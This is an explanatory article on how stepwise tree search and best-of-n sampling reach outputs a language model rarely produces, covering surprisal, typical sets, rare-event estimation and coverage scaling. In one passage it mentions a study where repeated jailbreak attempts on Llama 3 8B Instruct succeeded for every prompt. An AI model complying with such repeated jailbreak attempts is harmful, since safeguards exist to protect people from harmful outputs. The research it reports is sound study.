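# How stepwise tree search reaches text that a language model would almost never sample

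## How a language model produces text, and where selection can enter

A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. To write a letter, a program or a mathematical proof, the system draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on an enormous quantity of ordinary writing, so the output mostly resembles ordinary writing. Some texts that people want, such as a correct proof of a hard theorem, do not resemble it much. The model may give such a proof some probability, but so little that random sampling would practically never produce it.

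The usual remedy is to generate several candidates and select among them. Selection can happen after the candidates are finished or repeatedly during generation, in which case the procedure searches a tree of unfinished texts. For any selection method, the question is how unlikely an output it can find, starting from a model that has learned to imitate ordinary text, and how much computation that takes.

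### Tokens and their probabilities

Sampling means drawing one item after another at random, according to the probabilities a language model computes. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, so a random draw yields "all" a little less than half the time. If "all" is drawn, the text becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model computes new probabilities of 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". The probability of "the" has more than doubled because of a word the model itself supplied.

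The items are tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character, and the space before a word usually belongs to that word's token. Common words tend to have their own token, while rare words tend to be split into several. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, shows a tokenizer that has a single token for "trumpet" but splits "flugelhorn" into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a 500-word page takes about 670 separate draws.

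A language model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. For each token, the network computes a number called the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since *e* to any power is greater than zero, every token gets some probability at every position, including tokens that make no sense there, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. A language model whose probabilities haven't been altered can therefore produce any text in principle, though most texts are extremely unlikely.

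Training a language model on ordinary writing is called pretraining. Many models are then trained further on instructions and good responses to them. Either kind can serve as the base model, which is the language model that proposes the candidates. We measure how unlikely an output is by the probability the base model gives it before any selection.

### From single tokens to whole texts

The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its tokens by the chain rule. For an output of *T* tokens *y*₁, …, *y*_T in response to a prompt *x*,

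P(*y*₁, …, *y*_T | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{T−1}).

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The product is the joint probability of the sequence. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the four-token output "cats are playful ." to explain it, the full stop being a token like any other. With some invented numbers the calculation runs like this:

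| Token | Probability, given what precedes it | Joint probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| are | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| playful | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.00004 |

The sentence has a joint probability of 1 in 25,000, although the rarest of its four tokens had a probability of 1 in 100 and the others were fairly ordinary. The probability of a longer text is a product of more factors below 1, so nearly every particular long text is improbable, including dull ones. Any measure of improbability has to account for this.

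*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, notes that drawing one token at a time is mathematically equivalent to drawing a complete sequence at once from the joint distribution. Repeated sampling from this imaginary model will therefore produce "cats are playful." about once in 25,000 attempts.

### Temperature and truncation

Few systems sample from the untouched probabilities. Two adjustments are common, and both matter for what a later selection can find.

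Before the softmax, the program divides every logit by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Below 1, likely tokens become more probable and unlikely ones less so. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. Above 1, the differences in probability shrink, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

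Truncation removes tokens altogether. In top-*k* sampling the program keeps the *k* most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1. In top-*p* or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, it keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold *p*. Applied to the four candidates after "So long and thanks for", the settings give these results:

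| Next word | Untouched | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-*k*, *k* = 2 | Top-*p*, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The number of words top-*p* keeps varies by position. With the same threshold of 0.9, it keeps three words here but only two at the next position, where "the" and "your" have a combined probability of 0.94. Top-*k* keeps the same number at every position, and Holtzman and colleagues object that no single *k* suits both a position with hundreds of reasonable continuations and a position with one.

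Truncation is meant to remove the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together are sampled too often. A single absurd token can derail everything after it. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to truncate. The model's probabilities only estimate how people continue a text, and some tokens with a small estimated probability may have a true probability of zero. The paper proves that discarding every token below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero.

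Truncation makes some improbable text impossible to sample. With *k* = 2 in the example, no output can continue with "your", no matter how many outputs the program draws or how good the later selection is. If a top-*p* rule cuts "playful" after "cats are", the probability of "cats are playful." falls from 1 in 25,000 to zero. High temperature makes all rare tokens more frequent, so most of what it adds is noise. Unlike selection, neither adjustment takes into account whether the resulting text is good.

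### Generation as a tree

All the texts that a model could produce from one prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt with no output yet. It has one branch for each possible first token, each of those branches leads to a node with one branch for each possible second token, and so on. Each node before the leaves is an unfinished text, or prefix, and each branch adds one token. A path ends when the model emits the token that marks the end of the output, or when the text reaches a maximum length. The leaves, where paths end, are the complete outputs.

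Xiao and Zhu draw "cats are playful ." as a path from the root through four nodes, each labeled with the probability of one token. Many other outputs start the same way. For example, "cats are asleep ." would follow the same path for two tokens and then branch off.

In this tree, the chain rule describes how probability divides between the root and the leaves. A total probability of 1 starts at the root and splits at every node in proportion to the next-token probabilities. The amount that reaches a leaf is the joint probability of that output. In the example, 0.01 reaches the node "cats are", so the probabilities of all outputs that begin with those words add up to 0.01. Plain sampling is a single walk from the root to a leaf that picks each branch with the model's next-token probability and never backtracks.

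The tree is too large to inspect in full. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of only four tokens. Any practical method visits a tiny fraction of the leaves, and methods differ in how they choose which leaves to visit.

A step is whatever unit of text the search procedure chooses between. It can be a single token, but proofs and worked solutions to mathematics problems divide naturally into longer steps, so each branch can also be a whole line, sentence or block of reasoning that the model has sampled. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing a step size. Small steps allow more flexible guidance but give the tree more branches, so the search takes more computation, while large steps keep the tree small but make the feedback coarse.

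### Selecting at the leaves or along the way

Selection can enter at the leaves. The program walks from root to leaf several times, scores each complete output and keeps the best. The scores don't affect the walks, so if a solution goes wrong in its second line, the model still writes the remaining lines before the program scores it.

Selection can also enter at the nodes, before the text is finished. In stepwise selection, the program drafts several candidates for the next step, scores the resulting unfinished texts, keeps one or a few, and drafts the following step only from those. Such a search needs a way to represent an unfinished text, a way to propose continuations, a scorer, and a rule for what to extend next. Depending on that rule, it can drop a line of reasoning early, spend more effort on a promising one, or backtrack, which means returning to an earlier node and trying a different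 branch. Neither kind of selection changes the model. The scores in a search guide work only on the current problem, which Wei and colleagues contrast with reinforcement learning, where rewards permanently change the model's parameters.

Choosing among complete drafts and choosing among candidates at each step can require the same amount of generated text but different numbers of scores. For a ten-step solution, sixteen complete drafts require 160 steps of generated text and 16 scores. A program that drafts sixteen candidates for each step and keeps one also generates 160 steps, but it needs 160 scores. If the scorer is itself a large language model, producing those scores can take as much computation as generating the text. Discarded text also uses computation, and providers may charge for it. OpenAI, for example, charges customers who request several completions for the tokens in all of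 them.

### Two kinds of scorer

Selecting at the leaves requires an outcome scorer, which is anything that rates a complete output. For code, the scorer can be a set of unit tests. If a function is meant to sort dates, each test runs it on one list and checks the result against the correct order, and the score is the number of tests passed. A proof checker can score formal proofs. Where no such mechanical check exists, people use a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements to score outputs, or prompt another language model to grade the answer.

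Stepwise selection needs a step scorer, which rates an unfinished output. A teacher does something similar when reading a student's unfinished proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. If the student has written the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1 and added them to get 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, the teacher can tell that the proof is on track. Another student, who has written only that 3 + 5 is 8, 7 + 9 is 16 and 11 + 1 is 12, has made true statements but is no closer to a proof.

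The second student shows that "rating a step" can mean judging whether the steps so far are correct or predicting whether they are likely to lead to success. Researchers use several names for scorers of unfinished text (process verifier, process reward model, value function) and do not always distinguish between the two meanings. Welleck and colleagues describe a value function as a predictor of whether the solution so far will eventually be correct, or more generally of its expected reward. More precisely, the value of an unfinished text is the expected final score if a stated policy, such as plain sampling from the base model, completes the text from that point. The value depends on the policy as well as the text, so even a promising start has a low value if the policy cannot complete it successfully.

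Good step scorers are harder to find than good outcome scorers. Unit tests cannot run on half a function. A proof checker can confirm that the steps so far are valid, but not whether they are likely to lead to a complete proof. Researchers can train a network on human ratings of individual steps, but Xiao and Zhu observe that collecting these ratings takes far more labour than marking final answers. An inaccurate scorer may also discard a path that would have succeeded. The methods differ largely in where their step scores come from.

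### Four methods

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* complete outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest outcome score. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, extends all of them at each step and retains only the best-scoring extensions. In its classic form, the score is the model's own probability. Tree of thoughts uses larger steps, typically a short passage of reasoning each, and has a language model propose the steps and rate how promising they are. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree unevenly over many passes. It returns to branches that have scored well while still exploring ones it has rarely visited, and it revises its estimate of a branch after each pass through it.

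## How to measure how improbable an output is

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, so a token with probability 1/*e*, about 0.37, has a surprisal of 1 nat. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. The four tokens of "cats are playful." have surprisals of 3.0, 1.6, 4.6 and 0.9 nats, so the sentence has a surprisal of 10.1 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 25,000.

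If a model's answers average 1 nat of surprisal per token, a 500-token answer has a surprisal of about 500 nats and a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The probability is this low mostly because the answer is long.

### The typical set

Entropy is a benchmark for the surprisal of a long text. The entropy of a next-token distribution is the average surprisal of a token drawn from it. After "So long and thanks for", the most likely word, "all", has a surprisal of 0.82 nats and the least likely, "that", has 2.53. Averaging the surprisals of all four candidates, weighted by their probabilities, gives an entropy of 1.21 nats. Over a long sampled text, surprisals above the entropy at their position largely cancel out those below it, so the total surprisal is close to the sum of the entropies.

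Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that as a text sampled from a language model gets longer, the probability that its surprisal per token differs from the average entropy by more than any fixed amount falls to zero. This holds even though each token's distribution depends on everything before it. Information theorists call such a result an asymptotic equipartition property, and they call the set of texts within the margin the typical set. The theorem concerns the limit of very long texts, but in experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the surprisal of sampled texts also stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy throughout.

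The most probable text usually lies outside the typical set. Mudireddy and colleagues describe a toy model with two tokens, which repeats the previous token with a probability of, say, 0.9 and otherwise switches. Its most probable 100-token output never switches and has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular output with ten switches is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such outputs, and together they make up 13% of samples. Outputs with between 4 and 16 switches make up 97%. Sampling therefore hardly ever produces the most probable output, and a program that searches for high-probability text moves away from typical text, as does one that searches for rare text.

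### Surprisal in excess of entropy

This suggests a measure that allows for length. For each token, take the surprisal, subtract the entropy *H*_t of the distribution at that position, and add up the differences:

excess surprisal = Σ_t [ −ln P(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1}) − *H*_t ].

Dividing by the standard deviation that the same distributions predict shows whether the excess is large. Take a 500-token answer with an entropy of 1 nat at every position and a standard deviation of 1 nat per token. The expected surprisal is 500 nats, and the standard deviation of the total is √500, about 22 nats. An answer with a surprisal of 612 nats has an excess of 112, or five standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, at most 1 draw in 25 strays that far. The true share is usually far smaller. (The argument by which Mudireddy and colleagues carry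 the inequality over to language models is, as they acknowledge, an informal one.)

They also measured texts that Llama 3.1 8B had not written. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro each had a surprisal several standard deviations above the entropy. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had surprisals several standard deviations below it. Llama had evidently memorised these excerpts, so it gave each next token a higher probability than it tends to give in text it samples itself.

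Excess surprisal shows whether a text looks like a draw from the model, but not whether it achieves something the model rarely achieves. If a model writes each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, every 40-digit output has the same surprisal and an excess of exactly zero, including the one output in a trillion that correctly answers a hard problem. Similarly, a correct proof in ordinary mathematical prose can be rare without containing any unusual token, while a page of gibberish has a very large excess.

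### One string and the whole success event

What a search is after is seldom one particular string. The success event *S* is the set of all outputs that would count as the thing sought, and its probability is the sum over its members:

P(*S* | *x*) = Σ_{*y* in *S*} P(*y* | *x*).

The summed probability of all near-exact copies of a text can be much larger than the probability of any one copy. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely Llama 1 13B, an older model, is to continue a passage from *The Great Gatsby* as the book does, when the model samples each token from its 40 most probable. The exact continuation has a probability of 0.1431. Two slightly different continuations have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the probability of a near-exact copy is at least 0.3579.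 This is a lower bound because there are too many variants to add up. With a vocabulary of 32,000, more than 10¹² strings differ from a 50-token text in no more than two tokens. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search to find the most probable variants, and the total leaves out any that the search drops.

Memorised text is the easy case, since a few strings hold much of the probability. With a proof, the gap between string and event can span many orders of magnitude. The chain rule separates the two parts. For any string *y* in *S*,

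P(*y* | *x*) = P(*S* | *x*) × P(*y* | *S*, *x*),

where the last factor is the probability of this particular wording, given that the output succeeds at all. Suppose a proof has 100 places where either of two phrasings would do equally well. That makes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, wordings. If each has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the model finds the proof with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Of the 92 nats of surprisal in the string, 69 come from the choice of phrasing and only 23 from the idea. Different routes to the same result add still more to the event. (A tree search that treats two wordings of one step as separate branches splits the step's probability in the same way.)

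The relevant probability for sampling is that of the success event, because a program that draws complete outputs needs about 1/P(*S* | *x*) of them, on average, to get one success. *S* has to be fixed in advance, because people who choose it after reading the output can narrow it down to that single string. The scorer that decides which outputs belong to *S* also has to wrongly accept outputs less often than the event occurs. If it wrongly accepts one answer in a million and the true success rate is one in a billion, it will accept about a thousand wrong answers for every right one.

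### The likelihood ratio

Excess surprisal and the probability of the success event both describe the base model. To measure what a selection procedure adds, one can compare the probability *Q* with which the procedure produces an output to the probability P under the base model:

likelihood ratio = *Q*(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x*).

If a procedure returns "cats are playful." in one run out of fifty, and the base model samples it with probability 0.00004, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.00004 = 500. Length alone doesn't change the ratio, because a token that selection leaves as likely as before contributes a factor of 1. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the procedure's outputs gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the procedure's overall output distribution has moved from the base model's.

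The ratio can also mislead for single strings. Greedy decoding always returns the same text, so *Q* is 1. If that text has 500 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats, the base model gives it a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰ and the ratio is about 10⁶⁵, even though no scorer was used. The ratio of event probabilities, *Q*(*S* | *x*) / P(*S* | *x*), avoids this problem. If a search solves a problem in 30 of 100 runs and plain sampling solves it in 3 of 10,000, the search has made success about 1,000 times more probable. Counting successes also avoids having to calculate *Q* for a given string, which is often impossible because many different sequences of drafts, scores and deletions can lead a search to the same text. However, the ratio doesn't show how probable success was under plain sampling, and a 1,000-fold increase from 0.0003 to 0.3 is much more useful than one from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹.

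### Estimating events too rare to sample

For common events, P(*S* | *x*) can be estimated as the share of sampled outputs that succeed. Rare events need many more samples. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an event with a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and that reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000. By the same arithmetic, if *n* draws contain no success, the probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ten thousand failures therefore put the probability below about 0.0003, but they can't show that it is as low as 10⁻⁹.

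Methods that go further are recent, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the subject as still in its infancy. In an early attempt, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied very small models with one, two or four layers. They drew prompts at random and set the temperature to 0, so the output depended only on the prompt. One kind of prompt was "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next position. They chose tokens whose probability of being the top choice was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, established the true probabilities with about 4 billion runs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

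Importance sampling, which they tested in two versions, draws from a different distribution *q* that makes the event more common, and then corrects for having done so. With *p* as the original distribution,

P(event) = average over draws *z* from *q* of [ *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*) if the event occurs, 0 otherwise ].

If one in ten prompts drawn from *q* produces the event, and each of those prompts is 100,000 times more probable under *q* than under *p*, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶. One version of this method raised the probability of helpful tokens at each position of the prompt separately. The other changed the prompt one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that only work together.

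Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no examples of the event. It fits a probability distribution to the network's activations and estimates the event's probability from the tail. In the better version, they split the network's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and paired each sample's first part with every sample's second part, so 65,536 real samples can yield about 4 billion artificial ones.

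Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Its random-walk version worked better on larger models and its simpler version on smaller ones. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an example of the event. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

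These methods don't transfer directly to a long proof. Wu and Hilton estimated the chance of one token over random prompts, a setting they call unrealistic, while a search starts from one prompt and the randomness comes from sampling hundreds of tokens in succession. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to complete answers to a fixed prompt. They drew the answers from a modified copy of the model and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Length makes this harder, because the correction *p*/*q* is a product over tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at every token, always in the same direction, the correction for a 500-token text reaches 1.1⁵⁰⁰, about 5 × 10²⁰. Real differences partly cancel, but a few outputs with huge weights can still dominate the estimate.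 One remedy Angell and colleagues use is to return to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes all later ratios equal to 1. The sample may still miss successes that the modified model almost never produces, and then the estimate is likely to be too low.

A program called BEAVER avoids random draws altogether. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, build the tree of prefixes explicitly and always work next on the most probable unresolved text. If it is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is complete, a checker decides whether it has the property in question. At any moment,

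lower bound = total probability of the complete outputs that passed,
upper bound = 1 − total probability of the complete outputs that failed.

If outputs with a total probability of 0.30 have passed and outputs with a total probability of 0.50 have failed, the true probability of passing must lie between 0.30 and 0.50. The remaining 0.20 belongs to texts that BEAVER hasn't resolved. BEAVER stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its computing limit.

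The experiments used a tolerance of 0.01 or 0.001 and limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens. Even so, on a test of whether responses were free of toxic language, the average bounds for the five models were still between about 0.2 and 0.4 apart. The gap stays wide because a prefix becomes less probable as it gets longer. At 1 nat per token, a typical prefix drops below a probability of 0.001 after seven tokens, and BEAVER then stops exploring it. For a 500-token answer, nearly all the probability would stay unresolved, and the bounds would remain close to 0 and 1. Finding a few successful outputs would raise the lower bound a little, but to prove that an event has a probability below 10⁻⁹, BEAVER would have to find failing outputs that hold all but a billionth of the total probability. Wadhwa and colleagues list the rapid growth of the search space with length as a limitation.

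*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that is better suited to long outputs and closely resembles stepwise selection. The base model writes many texts in parallel, each with an equal weight. At intervals the program groups the unfinished texts by how promising they look, copies texts in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose 2 of 1,000 drafts look promising, with a combined weight of 0.002. The program replaces them with 500 copies that weigh 0.000004 each, and the model continues every copy separately. If 50 of the copies succeed and no other draft does, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.000004 = 0.0002.

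Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the drafts. But a bad grouping makes the estimate erratic, with many runs returning zero and an occasional run returning a value that is far too high. They group the drafts by the model's internal activations, which can contain early signs of how a text will turn out. If the unfinished text contains no such signs, copying drafts works no better than plain sampling.

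## Best-of-n sampling and its limit near 1/n

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* complete, independent outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. If the scorer never makes a mistake, which is nearly true of a proof checker, the procedure succeeds whenever at least one output is in the success event *S*. The chance of this depends only on *n* and on the event's probability under the base model, *p* = P(*S* | *x*).

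### The chance of at least one success

A single draw fails with probability 1 − *p*. The draws are independent, so all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| | *n* = 100 | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 10⁻² | 0.63 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| *p* = 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.63 | almost 1 |
| *p* = 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

For small *p*, the chance that all *n* draws fail, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is close to e^(−*np*), so the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of successes. That chance is 63% with *n* = 1/*p*, 95% with three times as many draws, and just under 10% with a tenth as many. Below that, it is roughly *np*. So *n* has to be about 1/*p* for a good chance of success. If *p* is 10⁻²⁰, that means about 10²⁰ draws, which would take about three million years at a million answers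 per second.

Drawing *n* samples typically reaches events with a surprisal of up to about ln *n* nats, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 draws and 13.8 for a million. Doubling the number of draws raises this limit by only 0.69 nats, and an event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ has a surprisal of 46 nats.

### Why no output gains more than a factor of n

A better scorer doesn't remove this limit. The proof takes two lines:

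The program can return *y* only if it draws *y* at least once, and the chance of that in *n* draws is at most *n* × P(*y* | *x*). Therefore *Q*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *n* × P(*y* | *x*), and the likelihood ratio is at most *n*.

The same argument works for a set *S* of outputs, so *Q*(*S* | *x*) is at most *n* × P(*S* | *x*). This bound doesn't depend on the scorer, so it holds for every rule that returns one of the *n* drafts.

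Most outputs gain much less than a factor of *n*, and many lose. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for the case in which no two outputs have the same score. Let *F* be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The program returns *y* if all *n* draws score no higher than *y* but not all of them score lower, so

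*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *F*ⁿ − (*F*⁻)ⁿ.

If *y* itself is very improbable, the likelihood ratio is about *n* × *F*ⁿ⁻¹. With ten draws, an output at the top of the score range becomes ten times as probable, one that outscores 90% of samples becomes 3.9 times as probable, and a median-scoring output becomes a fiftieth as probable.

The resulting KL divergence from the base model is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 8.2 nats for *n* = 10,000. Many papers had used this formula as the exact value before Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact if the draws are unlikely to contain the same text twice. If δ is the probability of the model's most probable output, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, so to guarantee a small error with 10,000 draws, δ has to be well below 1 in 200 million. For long answers, δ is usually far smaller than that.

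The formula fails badly when the best output is common. In a counterexample from the same paper, a model has two equally probable outputs and the scorer rates one higher. Selection can raise that output's probability from 0.5 to at most 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

Tied scores have a similar effect. A proof checker gives every valid proof the same score, so further draws don't favour one valid proof over another. If the valid proofs have a total probability of 0.01, no proof can become more than 100 times as probable, and the KL divergence levels off at ln 100, or 4.6 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to scorers with ties and showed that the formula is exact for an infinite set of outputs with distinct, continuously distributed scores.

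### What has a probability near 1/n

The limit near 1/*n* applies to the probability of success or of reaching a given score, not to the probability of the winning string. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of *n* draws beats a fresh sample with probability at most *n*/(*n* + 1). With 10,000 draws and no ties, the winner typically ranks around the top ten-thousandth of the base model's outputs by score.

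The winning string itself is far less probable than 1/*n*. Best-of-10,000 raises the probability of the earlier 500-token answer from about 10⁻²¹⁷ to at most about 10⁻²¹³, and the 9,999 losing answers are about as improbable. For the proof with 10³⁰ possible wordings, finding any one of them takes about 10¹⁰ draws, while finding a particular one would take about 10⁴⁰. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that, with graded scores, *n* has to exceed 1/P(*x*\*) to return the highest-scoring output *x*\* reliably. That is infeasible for long texts, but an output that scores in the top 0.01% is usually good enough.

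### How coverage grows

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of *n* draws is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 independent draws per problem. For software bugs they used up to 250, and each draw was a complete attempt by a model with tools.

| Model | Problems | Coverage, one draw | Coverage, all draws |
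|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% |

None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 draws. By the 3/*n* rule, their success rate on any one of those problems is probably below 0.0003. These models are weak by 2026 standards, but the same arithmetic applies to strong ones.

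For several models, coverage grew by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in *n*, much more slowly than the success formula would suggest. If Gemma had a 0.02% chance on every CodeContests problem, 10,000 draws would solve 86% of them, but it actually solved 7.1%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average success rate in the formula always overstates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. A few easier problems account for most of the average, and once the model has solved them, further draws on them don't increase coverage.

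The slow growth seemed puzzling because the chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially with *n*. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential fall on 128 MATH problems and found that the average improves slowly because of how success rates are spread across problems. After *n* draws, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a success rate *p* below about 1/*n*, so the coverage curve depends on how many such problems there are. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the unsolved share is 1/(*n* + 1), and ten times as many draws leave about a tenth as many failures. But on a single problem with *p* = 0.01, going from 100 draws to 1,000 cuts the chance of failure from 37% to 0.004%.

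Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share falls as *n*^(−*b*) for large *n* if and only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). They also checked a case where the power law was absent, from an earlier study of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). Repeated attempts on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded for every test prompt. There was no group of nearly impossible prompts, and the unsolved share fell faster than a power law.

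When the number of draws is too large to run, coverage can only be estimated by extending such curves. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1, to the success rates and calculates coverage at larger *n* from it. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that *n* draws per problem determine only *n* moments of the distribution of success rates, even with an unlimited supply of problems. Many distributions fit the same data but give different coverage beyond *n*. A forecast for a billion draws based on a test with 10,000 therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

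*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests models on much harder problems. It uses 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the benchmark run, with one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 each, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two. Further attempts brought the total to five. Astra succeeded in six of six attempts on one conjecture, four of four on another, two of four on a third, and one of three on each of the last two. On 56 others, all 172 attempts failed.

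That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance, the chance of six successes out of six would be one in seven million, so the success rates clearly differ a great deal between conjectures, as in the older data. The attempts weren't best-of-*n* sampling, though. Budgets and agent set-ups varied, so the attempts weren't draws from one distribution, and the model wrote, tested and revised for hours within each attempt. The rates therefore describe an agent that already searches, not the base model.

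There were also too few attempts to show that any conjecture was out of reach. Even five independent failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 45% per attempt. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source. Astra had failed on at least twelve of those 17 in Epoch's September report.

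### When the scorer makes mistakes

High coverage is useful only if somebody can recognise the correct answer among the drafts. Brown and colleagues tested what happens without a reliable checker, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 draws to 98.44% at 10,000. When majority voting or a reward model chose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

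Majority voting can't benefit from rare correct answers, because it returns the most common answer. Bay and Yearick point out that when the most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes voting return it more reliably.

A reward model can pick out a rare correct answer, but drawing *n* samples also raises the chance of including a wrong answer that it scores highly, by up to a factor of *n*. If one output in 10,000 is wrong but gets an extremely high score, 10,000 draws will include at least one such output 63% of the time. Unit tests have milder versions of this problem. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, so a program that tries many solutions may keep one that passed by luck. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct, which lowers *p*.

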